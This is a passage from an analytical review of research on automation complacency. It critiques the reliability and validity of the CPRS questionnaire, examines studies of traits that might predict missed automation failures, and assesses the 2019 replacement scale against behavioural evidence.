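Neither of two possible innocent explanations fully accounts for the mismatch. Singh and colleagues wrote that they had analysed all 20 statements, including fillers, but the eigenvalue of 3.05 is 19.1% of 16 and only 15% of 20, and the other four percentages also fit 16. Analysing 20 statements would in any case lower the ceiling on alpha slightly, to 0.71. The 0.90 might come from the 44 students who took the retest, since Singh and colleagues mentioned it again when describing that retest. But this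 would not explain the factors' own alphas, which appear beside the eigenvalues in one table.

The published eigenvalues may instead describe the factors after rotation, which spreads the variation more evenly among them. The largest eigenvalue before rotation could then have been higher than 3.05. But rotation does not change the sum of the five eigenvalues, which is 8.51. Since each statement belongs to only one factor, the minimum eigenvalues for the five sets can also be added, and they total 12.94. If the alphas were right, five factors would have accounted for at least 81% of the variation, but Singh and colleagues reported 53.2%.

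The mistake could be in the eigenvalues, but it is much more likely to be in the alphas. An alpha of 0.95 for the two safety statements means they correlated at 0.90 or higher. One statement compares a cash machine with a bank teller, and the other is about programming a video recorder, so students would have had to give nearly the same answer to both almost every time. Among the online workers, the alpha of 0.34 implies a correlation of about 0.2, which is far more believable.

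The spread of the totals supports the same conclusion. The total had a standard deviation of 6.09. If alpha were 0.90, answers to a typical statement would have a standard deviation of only 0.6 of a point, compared with nearly 0.9 if alpha were at the ceiling. Answers to the ten statements of the 2019 scale, also on five points, had standard deviations between 0.66 and 1.03.

The 1993 figures conflict with each other, which casts doubt on the original alphas regardless of any later sample. How the conflict arose is unknown. The online workers' alphas would not have been enough on their own, because the workers answered 12 statements rather than 16, about 25 years later, when card catalogues and video recorders had largely disappeared. Both changes could lower alpha.

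Singh and colleagues had also given the questionnaire to 175 undergraduates at Drexel University. They again found five factors with high alphas, and Gawron describes the results as similar. The replication supports the general pattern of answers, but the second set of alphas does little to confirm the first if the researchers calculated both in the same way. In 2008, Singh, Singh and colleagues repeated the original figures of 0.90 and 0.87 without qualification in *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems*, a review that shares its first author with the scale.

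### How much the lower reliability matters

A scale with an alpha of about 0.7 can still be useful. Singh and colleagues cited a rule of thumb that 0.7 is adequate in the early stages of research, while a widely used scale should reach 0.8. On the corrected figures, the CPRS could at best have just met the 0.7 standard in 1993.

The retest correlation of 0.87 still stands, because alpha shows whether people who favour one kind of automation also favour the others, whereas a retest shows whether they give the same answers later. A person can like cash machines and distrust robotic surgery for years. The CPRS may therefore be a fairly stable record of opinions that are not closely related to one another. However, fewer than a third of the students returned the second copy, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. With 44 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere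 from about 0.77 to 0.93.

If the CPRS has a reliability of 0.90, a student's total is likely to be within about four points of the score that a perfectly reliable version would give, but at 0.72 the margin grows to about six points, roughly one standard deviation. An airline that used the scale to pick out complacency-prone applicants would misclassify many whose scores fell near the middle.

A lower alpha matters less for research that compares groups or correlates the total with behaviour, because those results are calculated from people's scores without using alpha. Unreliable scores tend to weaken correlations, so a faint link between the CPRS and missed failures in a study may underestimate the true one. The correction is modest, though. Replacing 0.90 with 0.72 in the standard formula raises the estimated true correlation by about 12%, which would turn 0.20 into 0.22.

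The separate factor scores are the least reliable. Researchers who report different effects for trust-related and reliance-related complacency are depending on scores based on two to four statements each. In the only later sample considered here, three of the four sets of statements had alphas below 0.4, a level at which most of the difference between two people's scores is noise.

### What the statements ask about

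Reliability is how consistently a questionnaire measures something, whatever that something is. To find evidence of what the CPRS measures, Singh and colleagues compared it with an existing questionnaire about using microcomputers for planning and decisions. The correlation was 0.05, practically zero, which they took as a sign that complacency potential differs from general attitudes to computers. The result is still awkward, because several CPRS statements are about preferring a computer to a person, and one would expect people who like computers to agree with them somewhat more often.

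Other comparisons in the 1993 study were also inconclusive. Older and better-educated students tended to score lower, and students with more computer experience tended to score higher, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant. The students were undergraduates, mostly around 20 years old, so their age and education varied too little to reveal much about how either related to scores.

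Among the online workers, the CPRS correlated at 0.54 with a questionnaire on the general tendency to trust machines. This fits the scale's content, since most of the known statements express approval of an everyday device, such as a scanner used for diagnosis, or a preference for it over a human alternative, such as a cash machine over a teller or ordering by computer over ordering through a sales representative. Only two mention aviation, although the researchers had drawn on aviation incident reports. They said they asked only about common devices, and did not test pilots, because the study was preliminary.

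Hardly any of the statements are about checking a machine. The closest describes a driver who has set the cruise control below the speed limit but worries, when passing a police radar trap, that it might not be working. That driver may well glance at the speedometer, which would be a way of supervising the machine. The other devices mostly work without a supervisor. People don't watch a cash machine for faults while doing two other tasks, and a patient having a scan can't monitor the scanner.

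The questionnaire also has no standard for how much confidence is too much. Singh and colleagues interpreted high scores on the confidence factor as overconfidence, but someone who agrees that automatic landing systems have made flying safer may be right. A well-informed engineer could score high by answering accurately, and a person with an unfounded fear of hospital scanners would score low. Moray's objection to the detection rate applies here too, because whether a favourable opinion of a machine is excessive depends on how good the machine is.

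Some statements combine two claims, which makes an answer hard to interpret. One is about choosing computer-aided laser surgery to remove a tumour because it is "more reliable and safer" than manual surgery. A respondent might think it more reliable but no safer, or choose it for another reason, such as a quicker recovery. Other statements require experience the respondent may not have had, such as owning a car with cruise control.

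This problem has worsened with time, because a student today may never have seen a card catalogue or set a video recorder and can only guess at an answer. In *Automation-Related Complacency into the 21st Century*, Radley replaced the old devices with current ones and gave the new version to 99 students at the University of Utah. The statement about the card catalogue became one about searching for a keyword in an online article. Another statement describes paying by card at a petrol station and not taking a receipt, trusting that the transfer is accurate. This is closer to complacent behaviour than most of the 1993 statements, because a receipt lets the customer check the payment.

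Radley expected people who used a technology more often to score higher, and compared frequent and infrequent users of six technologies on the four complacency factors. Two of the 24 comparisons were statistically significant, both for the same technology. Chance alone would produce about one significant result. Radley also kept the original factors without testing whether the new statements still formed them, so the revision updates the examples but leaves the older questions about the scale unanswered.

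The most direct evidence on what the CPRS leaves out comes from the online workers, who also responded to five statements about whether automation needs watching when one is busy. Their responses correlated at only 0.05 with their CPRS totals, so their opinions of cash machines and scanners were almost unrelated to whether they thought a running machine needed attention. The CPRS could still predict behaviour without measuring this belief. *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* (Singh, 1993) found that among people with high CPRS scores, those who scored higher detected fewer automation failures (a correlation of −0.42).

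## How well personal differences predict missed failures

The correlation of −0.42 among high scorers comes from an experiment that Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published in 1993, the year they introduced the CPRS. It had 24 participants, none of them pilots, and used the same tasks and reliability conditions as the Navy report's experiment, so it may be a second analysis of the same sessions. The main result was also the same, but this time the researchers looked for traits or moods that distinguished good supervisors from poor ones.

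Participants filled in the CPRS, a checklist of energetic arousal (how lively or tired a person feels), and the Eysenck Personality Inventory, which measures extraversion. Extraversion was unrelated to how well people monitored the gauges. People who felt energetic did better than tired people at first, but only when reliability was constant. Singh and colleagues called the relationships of CPRS scores and arousal to monitoring "modest".

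The result for extraversion is weak evidence that it makes no difference. A study of 24 people has at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true size is about 0.55 or more, which is rare for a personality trait. Thackray and Touchstone (1980) report in *An Exploratory Investigation of Various Assessment Instruments as Correlates of Complex Visual Monitoring Performance* that several earlier studies of simple watch-keeping had found that performance declined mainly among extraverts.

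The arousal result also depends on very few people. If half the participants had constant reliability, the comparison was between about six energetic people and six tired ones. But the much larger experiment by Griffiths and colleagues gives it some support, since students in that experiment handled automation failures less well when they were unusually tired. Arousal and fatigue change from hour to hour, so they may help predict when a person will miss a failure without showing who is generally prone to it.

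### The correlation among high scorers

Researchers often form a group of high scorers by splitting their sample at the median. If Singh and colleagues did this, their high group had 12 people, and the 95% confidence interval (the range of true correlations reasonably compatible with the data) would run from about −0.80 to +0.20. Within that group, people with higher scores could have been much worse at catching failures, or slightly better.

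The exact number of high scorers hardly matters, because a correlation of −0.42 is statistically significant by the usual two-sided test only with 23 or more people, which would leave at most one low scorer out of 24. Even if −0.42 were exactly right, it would predict individual performance poorly. Of two high scorers picked at random, the one with the higher score would catch fewer failures about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

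A median split also discards information, because it treats someone one point above the median the same as someone 15 points above it. If scores follow a bell curve and the true relationship is a straight line, the split weakens the correlation by about a fifth, which reduces precision about as much as losing a third of the participants. Some people also land in the wrong half by chance. With the CPRS's retest correlation of 0.87, about one person in six would change halves if they filled in the questionnaire again three months later.

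A relationship found only among high scorers would suggest a threshold above which more confidence in machines leads to more missed failures. People below it might all check about equally well. If detection instead fell steadily across the whole range of scores, the correlation should be stronger in the full sample than in its upper half, because scores vary more in the full sample. A correlation of −0.42 in the upper half would correspond to about −0.61 among all 24 people, which the researchers would probably have noticed.

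The remaining explanations are a threshold and chance. To support a threshold, a researcher would have to show that the correlations for high and low scorers differ by more than chance would explain. Even if the correlation among 12 low scorers were exactly zero, chance could easily produce the difference between 0 and −0.42 in groups this small. For an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, a researcher would need about 80 people in each group. The researcher should also choose the threshold before seeing the results, because the median depends on the sample and has no special connection with the score at which an attitude becomes dangerous.

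The theory behind the CPRS also implies that complacency potential should matter only under certain conditions, such as heavy workload. In their 2008 review, Singh and colleagues also listed inexperience with the equipment, fatigue, and poor communication within the crew or with the ground. A proper test therefore has to vary these conditions as well as the people.

### Boredom and absent-mindedness

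Prinzel, DeVries, Freeman and Mikulka came closer to such a test in 2001. According to Gawron, 40 undergraduates did the usual three tasks in two 40-minute sessions a day apart. They filled in the CPRS and a boredom-proneness scale of 28 yes-or-no questions, as well as the Cognitive Failures Questionnaire, which asks how often a person makes absent-minded mistakes such as failing to notice a signpost. The automation's reliability was constant for some participants and variable for others.

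DeVries's (2001) master's thesis, *An Examination of Individual Differences in Monitoring for Automation Failures*, covers the same three traits and almost certainly the same experiment as the team's report, so the two should count as one piece of evidence. DeVries concluded that personality influences whether someone becomes complacent.

*Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations* (Prinzel, 2002) gives the most detailed figures. People who scored above the median on the CPRS and used automation with constant reliability monitored the gauges significantly worse than the other three groups, which performed about equally well. This fits the theory that constant reliability produces complacency. It is also the best evidence that the CPRS predicts missed failures, although the group that did worse had only about ten people.

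High scorers' average tracking error was nearly twice that of low scorers (30.15 against 15.98), which complicates the explanation that they missed failures because they left the gauges to the automation. Doing so should have left them more attention for tracking, which they did by hand. Their worse performance on both tasks suggests that they were less skilled, less motivated or more easily distracted, but any of these should also have hurt their monitoring when reliability varied, and their monitoring did not suffer then.

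Some of the figures from this experiment are hard to reconcile. Gawron gives a correlation of 0.60 between the CPRS and boredom proneness. In Prinzel's account, high CPRS scorers averaged 25.87 on the boredom scale and low scorers 14.85, and that difference (F = 67.31) implies a correlation of about 0.8 between CPRS group and boredom. If the scores were normally distributed and linearly related, a median split could produce a correlation that high only if scores on the two questionnaires were almost perfectly correlated. If each of the 28 boredom questions was worth one point, high scorers also gave the bored answer to nearly 26 of them on average, which is hard to believe of about 20 ordinary students.

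Taken at face value, the correlations suggest that absent-mindedness matters more than boredom. Cognitive failure correlated at 0.71 with the CPRS and 0.72 with boredom proneness. Among people equally prone to cognitive failure, the correlation between the CPRS and boredom proneness would be about 0.18, as calculated for this report from the correlations. High CPRS scorers may therefore have missed failures because they were absent-minded, whatever they thought of automation. However, it is surprising that opinions about cash machines and hospital scanners were so closely related to lapses such as overlooking signposts, and a larger sample might not show the same relationship.

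Prinzel proposed that absent-mindedness could lead to complacency because absent-minded people given three tasks instead of one might run short of attention and cope by trusting the automation. In an earlier study by Grubb and colleagues, absent-minded people did as well as others at a watch-keeping task but found it more demanding. An experimenter could test this idea by giving the same people one task and then three, and checking whether absent-mindedness predicts missed failures only with three.

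Researchers also disagree about whether boredom contributes to complacency. Parasuraman and colleagues thought the two were separate, because people whose single task was to watch the gauges were presumably bored but still caught nearly every failure. Prinzel objected that they had measured neither boredom nor workload, and that boring tasks can be hard work. The second objection fits the resource theory of vigilance, which holds that sustaining attention takes considerable effort. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, contrasts this theory with an older view that watch-keeping is mentally undemanding. Under the resource theory, a person can be bored and overloaded at once, so the single-task result does not rule out a role for boredom.

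Evidence from working pilots suggests that any such role is small. In *Correlating Boredom Proneness and Automation Complacency in Modern Airline Pilots*, Bhana surveyed 273 pilots at a large US airline. Bhana measured complacency with a questionnaire based on incident reports rather than with the CPRS. Pilots reported how often they did things such as failing to cross-check a programmed route. Boredom proneness correlated at 0.18 with the total score, so it accounted for about 3% of the differences between pilots. The correlation was somewhat higher, at 0.31, for how bored pilots said they usually were on flights.

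With 273 people, the correlation of 0.18 is unlikely to be due to chance, but both measures are self-reports. Pilots who are frank about being bored may also be frank about taking shortcuts, which would produce a correlation even if boredom had no effect. Bhana asked how often pilots deliberately did certain things, to make the answers more dependable. This wording covers shortcuts that pilots choose to take, but not failures they never notice.

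Bhana also suggested that the risks of real flying may weaken the relationship. Many of the pilots wrote that they cross-checked the automation because they knew how serious the consequences of a mistake could be, and one mentioned fear of punishment by the FAA. If danger makes nearly everyone check carefully, a trait may have little effect in a cockpit even if it matters in a laboratory.

### Experiments in which the scale did not predict detection

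Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, also compared high and low CPRS scorers. They ran two experiments and analysed 36 students' results in each. The students did the usual three tasks, but the tracking task switched between manual and automatic control. In the first experiment, a computer switched the task for half the students based on their brain activity. In the second, half the students could press a button for ten seconds of automatic tracking. The rest could not control the switches, which followed another student's schedule.

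The automation on the gauges missed either 10% or 35% of malfunctions. Bailey and colleagues expected people with high scores on the complacency-potential rating scale (CPRS) to monitor the gauges less well, but they found no significant difference in either experiment. In the second experiment, the quality of the automation made more difference than CPRS scores. Students caught 91% of failures when the automation was poor and 80% when it was good.

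High scorers did worse on another measure in the first experiment. The screen also showed extra readings, such as oil pressure and GPS heading. After each 15-minute trial it went blank, and students had to recall five readings. High scorers got 54.5% right and low scorers 73.3%, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), even allowing for the five measures in each experiment. Bailey and colleagues thought high scorers trusted the automated processes and paid less attention to the overall state of the aircraft. But the difference did not reappear in the second experiment, and recalling a reading is not the same task as noticing that a machine has failed.

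These results do not rule out a link between the CPRS and missed failures. The groups in the two experiments caught between 77% and 89% of failures on average, compared with 33% under constant reliability in 1993. When most people catch most failures, a questionnaire has little variation to predict. The tracking task was also automatic some of the time, which eased the workload. With 18 high scorers and 18 low scorers, only a very large difference between them would have been likely to reach significance.

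### Confidence in one's own ability

How much people rely on automation may depend on what they think of themselves as well as what they think of machines. In a separate 2002 report, Prinzel tested whether self-efficacy, a person's belief in their ability to do a particular task, protects against complacency. The 30 participants were mostly student or newly qualified pilots, and the most experienced had flown for 110 hours.

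Participants first spent half an hour watching pairs of lines on a screen and pressing a key when the lines were slightly taller than usual. They then rated their confidence in their ability to do such a task, without hearing how they had done. Prinzel split them at the median into more confident and less confident groups. The two groups had performed about equally well, so the difference in confidence did not reflect a difference in measured skill.

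A week later, they began four half-hour sessions with the three cockpit tasks. Prinzel scored monitoring with a measure of sensitivity that takes account of false alarms:

A′ = [P(hit) + 1 − P(false alarm)] / 2

A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The confident group averaged 0.89 and the less confident group 0.74. If nobody had given a false alarm, these scores would correspond to detection rates of 78% and 48%. The gap was concentrated in the constant-reliability condition, as complacency theory would predict. In that condition, the less confident group did significantly worse than it did with variable reliability, and worse than the confident group did in either condition.

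The result reversed when the work became harder. Participants could hand the tracking task to the computer, and 87% of the less confident group did so, compared with none of the confident group. The confident participants then performed worse and reported a heavier workload. Prinzel called self-efficacy a "double-edged sword" because confidence can keep people checking the automation but also stop them from using it when they need help.

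Most of the less confident people had handed tracking, one of their three tasks, to automation, so the two groups no longer had the same job. The reversal therefore does not show that less confident people become better supervisors under pressure. A comparison with tracking kept manual for everyone would show whether confidence itself helps or hurts monitoring under a heavy load. The choice to automate tracking still matters in practice, because a pilot who refuses help has less attention left for other tasks.

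The original gap is also suspiciously large. The test statistic (F = 247.82, with 15 people in each group) implies that the two averages were more than five standard deviations apart, so the groups barely overlapped. Psychologists almost never find differences that large between people divided by a questionnaire, let alone between groups that had just performed equally well on another task. The direction of the effect is plausible, but another experiment would have to confirm its size before anyone could rely on it.

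### Age, memory and attention

Older people might rely too heavily on automation. Ho, Wheatley and Scialfa found in 2005 that older adults relied more than younger ones on an imperfect aid for managing medication. One proposed explanation is that working memory, the capacity to hold and use information for a short time, declines with age. This decline may make it harder to compare a machine's advice with the evidence or to remember how often the machine has been wrong.

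Leidheiser (2016), in *The Effects of Age and Working Memory Demands on Automation-Induced Complacency*, tested this explanation with 40 students and 42 people with an average age of 70. Participants had to choose the closest pair on a map of friendly and enemy units while watching for a call sign on the screen. An aid listed distances between units but gave wrong ones in 20% of trials. In half the trials it listed all nine possible pairs, and in the other half it ranked only the best three. The table shows how often participants chose the correct pair.

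| What the aid did | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Listed all pairs, correctly | 63% | 62% |
| Listed all pairs, with errors | 40% | 39% |
| Ranked the best three, correctly | 80% | 73% |
| Ranked the best three, with errors | 44% | 44% |

A person who follows the aid without checking will do well when it is right and badly when it is wrong, so a larger gap between the two suggests more complacency. The older adults' gap was no larger than the younger adults'. When the aid ranked the pairs, age accounted for less than 1% of the variation in a score that combined the gaps in accuracy and response time. But the older adults scored significantly higher on the CPRS. Their more favourable attitude to automation did not make them more reliant on this aid, which is evidence against treating the questionnaire as a substitute for observing behaviour.

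Older adults had 20 seconds for each trial and younger adults had ten, because people generally respond more slowly with age. On average, the older adults took about ten seconds and the younger adults about five. If the older adults had been given the same time limit as the younger ones, they might have had to follow the aid more often. More than three-quarters of the older adults had a college degree, so they may not represent older people in general.

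Working memory did not predict complacency either. Older adults with better working memory chose the correct pair more often, but the gap in their accuracy between trials with good and bad advice was not significantly smaller. Working memory seems to have helped them more with the task than with resisting the aid's mistakes.

Differences in cognitive ability may be more useful predictors when one failure follows another. *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures* describes an experiment in which 85 people monitored automated aircraft functions, and one failure sometimes followed another. People took longer to react to the second failure, a delay called cognitive lock-up. Those with better working memory and sustained attention reacted slightly faster to the first failure and had a larger advantage on the second.

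This is relevant to accidents such as Flight 401, in which a second problem arose while the crew were dealing with the first. However, the experiment measured reaction time, and a slow reaction is not always a miss. Its participants also expected to monitor the automated functions. An excellent memory will not help someone notice a change on a display they have stopped looking at.

### Good at one watch, poor at another

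Psychologists have known since Mackworth's early experiments that some people are consistently better at keeping watch than others. Thackray and Touchstone describe one experiment in which people who caught 92% of signals in the first hour caught 87% over the next three hours, while those who caught 70% at first later caught fewer than half. Other researchers found that people who did well in one session also tended to do well in later ones.

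Buckner and colleagues then found that this consistency disappeared when people moved to a different kind of watch-keeping task. Someone good at spotting a flicker may be poor at hearing a faint tone. This cast doubt on a general talent for vigilance, and on any questionnaire meant to measure it. Later studies, however, found that performance on one task was fairly closely related to performance on another when the two were similar in kind and in how hard the signals were to recognise.

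Prinzel's experiment on self-efficacy may be an example of poor transfer. The two groups had performed equally well at watching for taller lines, but a week later they differed greatly at supervising automated gauges while doing other work. Supervising automation during other work involves deciding when to look away from that work, which a simple line-watching test does not require.

Attempts to predict how well people keep watch from personality and ability tests have had limited success. In the largest attempt that Thackray and Touchstone describe, Waag collected 67 measures from each of 478 people. Only 19 were significantly related to the number of signals people caught, and the strongest, the person's sex, accounted for 4% of the variation. A combination of 12 measures accounted for about 16%, but it would probably account for less in a new group, because Waag chose the combination to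 fit these results.

McGrath and colleagues checked their predictors on a second set of results. Several tests had looked promising, but only one remained significantly related to performance. In that test, people put a dot in the middle of every O on a sheet filled with rows of Os. It seems to measure how long a person will persist at a pointless task.

In their own study, Thackray and Touchstone gave 45 people this test and others, producing 28 measures, and then had them monitor a simulated radar screen for two hours. The people whose performance declined most differed from those whose performance declined least on six of the 28 measures. One or two such differences would be expected by chance, so some of the six were probably real, but all the correlations with performance were low.

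Past performance on a similar monitoring task therefore seems to be the best predictor of how well someone will monitor a system. A fair test of the CPRS would measure whether it adds any predictive value to a short trial on the actual system, including some planted failures. If half an hour of observed supervision predicts later misses much better than the questionnaire, there would be little reason to survey people's attitudes to devices such as cash machines.

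### The predictors compared

The ratings below show the strength of the evidence that a predictor identifies people who will miss automation failures. A large survey can therefore rate lower than a small experiment if the survey included no failures.

| Predictor | Sample | Result | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPRS, among high scorers | Part of a sample of 24 non-pilots | Correlation of −0.42 with detection rate | Very weak, and compatible with no relationship |
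| CPRS, high against low | 40 students | High scorers monitored worse, but only with constant reliability | Weak, with about ten people in the key group and some conflicting figures |
| CPRS, high against low | Two experiments with 36 students each | No significant difference in failures caught | Weak evidence against, because people caught most failures |
| Extraversion | 24 non-pilots | No relationship | Very weak, because the sample was too small |
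| Energetic arousal | 24 non-pilots | Early advantage with constant reliability | Weak, but consistent with later results on fatigue |
| Boredom proneness | 273 airline pilots | Correlation of 0.18 with self-reported complacent habits | Weak, because the survey did not observe any failures |
| Absent-mindedness | 40 students | Correlation of 0.71 with the CPRS | Weak and indirect |
| Self-efficacy | 30 people, mostly new or student pilots | Sensitivity of 0.89 against 0.74, reversed under heavy workload | Weak, with an implausibly large effect |
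| Age | 82 younger and older adults | Older adults scored higher on the CPRS but relied no more on a faulty aid | Moderate evidence against, though older adults had more time |
| Working memory | The same 82 adults | Did not predict reliance on a faulty aid | Weak evidence against |
| Working memory and sustained attention | 85 people | Faster reactions to failures, especially the second | Moderate for speed, unknown for misses |
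| Performance on a similar watch | Several studies of watch-keeping | Fairly high correlations between similar tasks | Strong for simple watch-keeping, less certain for supervising automation |

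## The 2019 scale and what it changed

By the late 2010s, most researchers defined complacency by poor monitoring, but the CPRS mainly measures opinions of particular devices. Stephanie Merritt, a psychologist at the University of Missouri–St. Louis, and six colleagues therefore published a replacement in 2019. They wanted a questionnaire about how people divide their attention when they are busy, because experiments had found complacency under those conditions.

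They also left out the names of devices, because these had dated the CPRS and because covering all the automation people now use would take a great many statements. The new statements refer only to "automation" or "an automated system", so respondents can think of whatever automation they know best.

### Ten statements in two parts

Merritt wrote most of the statements herself, drawing on the research literature, and stopped when new ones began to repeat earlier ones. The team kept all ten statements. They recruited 500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments, and paid each person 50 cents to answer 60 questions. They then removed 25 people whose answers looked careless or highly unusual, which left 475.

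They split these people at random into two halves. In one half, factor analysis sorted the statements into two groups of five. In the other, a two-factor model fitted the answers far better than a one-factor model, although its fit was only adequate.

One part of the scale concerns workload, with statements such as "Automation should be used to ease people's workload." The other concerns monitoring, and includes "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time." People rate their agreement from 1 to 5, and the scorer reverses the ratings for two of the monitoring statements so that a high score on that part always means less inclination to monitor. Scores on the two parts correlated at only 0.14, so Merritt and colleagues recommended treating them as separate scales.

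The workload part has limited room to distinguish between people because nearly everyone agrees with it (the average was 4.03 out of 5). Answers to the monitoring statements varied more and depended on whether the statement was about duty or habit, a difference that a measure of complacency potential needs to capture. People agreed fairly firmly (4.0) that they should pay attention to the performance of an automated aid, but they were less sure (3.25) that they would watch it carefully for errors when they had a lot to do.

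One statement in the workload part says that when automation can help with something, it makes sense to pay more attention to one's other tasks. Its placement there is surprising because, in Parasuraman and Manzey's account, this shift of attention produces complacency. Answers to it were almost unrelated to the answers about monitoring, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.16. Respondents may not have considered that paying more attention to other tasks means paying less to the automated one. Or they may have thought, as Moray might, that a person can sensibly give most attention to other work and still check the machine often enough.

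### Complacency potential and propensity to trust

Propensity to trust machines is a person's stable tendency to trust or distrust machines in general, before learning anything about a particular one. Merritt published a questionnaire for it in 2011, with six statements such as "For the most part, I distrust machines." Complacency potential, as the 2019 paper uses the term, concerns how inclined a person is to monitor a machine that is already running. The two need not go together, because a distrustful person may have no time to check the machine and a trusting one may check it out of habit.

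The table shows how closely each questionnaire was related to propensity to trust and to the 12 published CPRS statements. "High expectations" is a short scale that measures the belief that automation rarely makes mistakes. The last column covers a test in which people said how often they would monitor automation in imaginary situations.

| Questionnaire | Correlation with the CPRS | Correlation with propensity to trust | Correlation with imagined monitoring |
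|---|---|---|---|
| CPRS | – | 0.54 | −0.08 |
| 2019 scale, workload part | 0.54 | 0.56 | −0.07 |
| 2019 scale, monitoring part | 0.05 | 0.16 | −0.38 |
| Propensity to trust | 0.54 | – | −0.15 |
| High expectations | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.25 |

The CPRS, the workload part of the new scale and propensity to trust correlate about equally with one another. Correcting for measurement error raises the three correlations to between 0.65 and 0.69. The three measures are distinct, but the CPRS and the workload part share a limitation because scores on both are closely tied to people's general trust in machines.

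The monitoring part is the main change. It shares less than 3% of its variation with propensity to trust and almost none with the CPRS, so it measures something the older questionnaires leave out. It measures a tendency to complacency only if high scorers behave more complacently.

### A test with imagined situations

Merritt and colleagues asked the same 475 people to imagine that they were very busy and to say how often they would monitor automation in five situations, including riding in a self-driving car and using the autopilot of a passenger jet full of people. Answers ran from 1 ("never") to 5 ("constantly").

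People with high scores on the monitoring part said they would watch less often. This relationship held when the researchers controlled for the CPRS, propensity to trust, expectations of automation and liking for multitasking. Neither the CPRS nor the workload part was significantly related to the answers.

The paper's abstract reports a correlation of −0.42, but its tables show that this figure is a regression coefficient. Among people with equal scores on the CPRS and the workload part, those who scored one point higher on the monitoring part gave answers 0.42 of a point lower on the scale from "never" to "constantly". The correlation is −0.38, which accounts for about 14% of the variation in answers. The paper also contradicts itself on the direction of the link. At one point it states that high scorers were less complacent, but its discussion section says they were more complacent, and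 the scoring of the statements supports this second reading.

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman also reported a figure of −0.42 in 1993, but the match is a coincidence. Their figure related high scorers' CPRS scores to the automation failures they caught in a simulated cockpit. The 2019 study used a different questionnaire and nobody in it supervised anything, so its result does not replicate the 1993 one.

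The imagined situations also resemble the questionnaire items. Someone who has just disagreed that they would watch automation carefully when busy will probably not say, a few minutes later, that they would constantly watch an autopilot while busy. For such similar questions, a correlation of −0.38 is rather low. Correcting for measurement error would strengthen it only to about −0.48, so people's general opinions about monitoring were an imperfect guide even to what they said they would do in particular cases.

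The choice of machine seems to explain part of the gap. The researchers had written five more situations with less dangerous automation, such as a robot vacuum cleaner and a spell checker, but dropped them because the answers formed a separate factor and consisted mostly of random error. This result fits poorly with a scale that treats complacency potential as one tendency covering all machines. A person may sensibly ignore a spell checker and watch a self-driving car closely, but can give only one answer to the statement that it is "not usually necessary to pay much attention to automation". Radley argued that the scale's general wording can conceal differences between the machines that respondents have in mind. Merritt and colleagues accepted that nobody had tested whether the tendency carries over from one machine to another.

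### Scores compared with behaviour

Merritt and colleagues called for studies comparing scores with eye movements or with delays in noticing failures. Few researchers seem to have done this. Harbarth, Gößwein and colleagues (2024) came closest in *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations*, which tested whether people follow wrong advice. They had 90 people solve 19 route-planning problems online. Each problem showed a map with a planned route, an alternative that an AI system supposedly recommended, and warnings about disruptions. In 15 problems the recommendation was right. In the other four, the disruption was not on the planned route, so anyone who studied the map could see that there was no reason to change.

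The participants followed 80% of the correct recommendations and 46% of the wrong ones. They then filled in a German version of the 2019 scale with "AI" in place of "automation". The statements again fell into two parts, this time with a correlation of 0.36 between the underlying factors. Neither part was significantly correlated with how often participants had followed wrong recommendations.

If scores were as closely related to behaviour as to the imagined situations, a study of 90 people would have had roughly a 95% chance of finding the link. The true relationship in this task is therefore probably weaker, though a study of this size could easily have missed a correlation of 0.2. The measure of behaviour was also coarse, because with four wrong recommendations each person could score only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

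The overall correlation may slightly understate the relationship because it pools two different groups. Half the participants saw a reason for each recommendation, such as an accident or snowfall. They followed wrong advice about 25 percentage points more often than the others but scored lower on the workload part (3.74 against 4.09). This pattern lowers the pooled correlation, though the published group differences suggest a shift of only about 0.1 for the workload part and less for the monitoring part.

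A more serious limitation is that the task gave people little reason to be complacent in the sense the scale is meant to measure. They had no second task and no time limit, although they were told to decide quickly. The monitoring part of the scale covers what people do when they are busy, and in theory complacency potential matters mainly then. Following a bad recommendation is also closer to automation bias than to neglecting a display. The result is a good reason not to use the scale to predict who will accept wrong advice from a route planner, but it doesn't show whether the scale would predict missed failures in a busy cockpit.

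The difference in workload scores is also a problem, because a stable tendency should not depend on which version of a route planner someone has just used. The difference may be due to chance, since a joint test of the two parts was not significant (p = 0.09). But researchers who give the scale after a task risk measuring people's reactions to the task. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* gives the same warning about a face-matching experiment in which the attitude questions came at the end. People in that experiment who thought well of the face-recognition aid also gained more from using it, so a favourable attitude can improve performance when the aid is good.

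### Results from questionnaires about trust

Researchers have more often compared behaviour with trust questionnaires. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, reanalysed data from three earlier projects in which an AI gave people recommendations. People's behaviour early in the interaction was a better predictor of compliance than a common questionnaire on predisposition to trust. This fits the older research on vigilance, in which performance on a similar task was the best predictor.

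*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a US Army experiment that used equipment much like that of the 1993 studies. Seventeen military aviators worked on a version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, with automation available for all four tasks. Aviators with a higher propensity to trust reported more trust in this particular automation, but neither kind of trust predicted how much they used it. Task type and workload mattered more, and aviators handed over tracking and fuel management more readily than the other tasks. With 17 people, the experiment could reliably detect only a very strong effect of personality. It also measured how much aviators used automation, which is a different decision from whether to check it.

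Some evidence points the other way. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes experiments in which people could consult a chatbot while answering questions. Accuracy was about 46% without help and fell to about 31% when the chatbot gave wrong answers. People who reported more general trust in technology were more likely to accept the wrong answers. Trust may matter more here because consulting the chatbot was optional, so people's attitudes could affect both whether they asked and whether they believed the reply.

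The monitoring part is nearly unrelated to propensity to trust, so none of these experiments can replace a test of it. They suggest that stated attitudes do not reliably predict behaviour, even when the questionnaire and the behaviour concern the same kind of machine.

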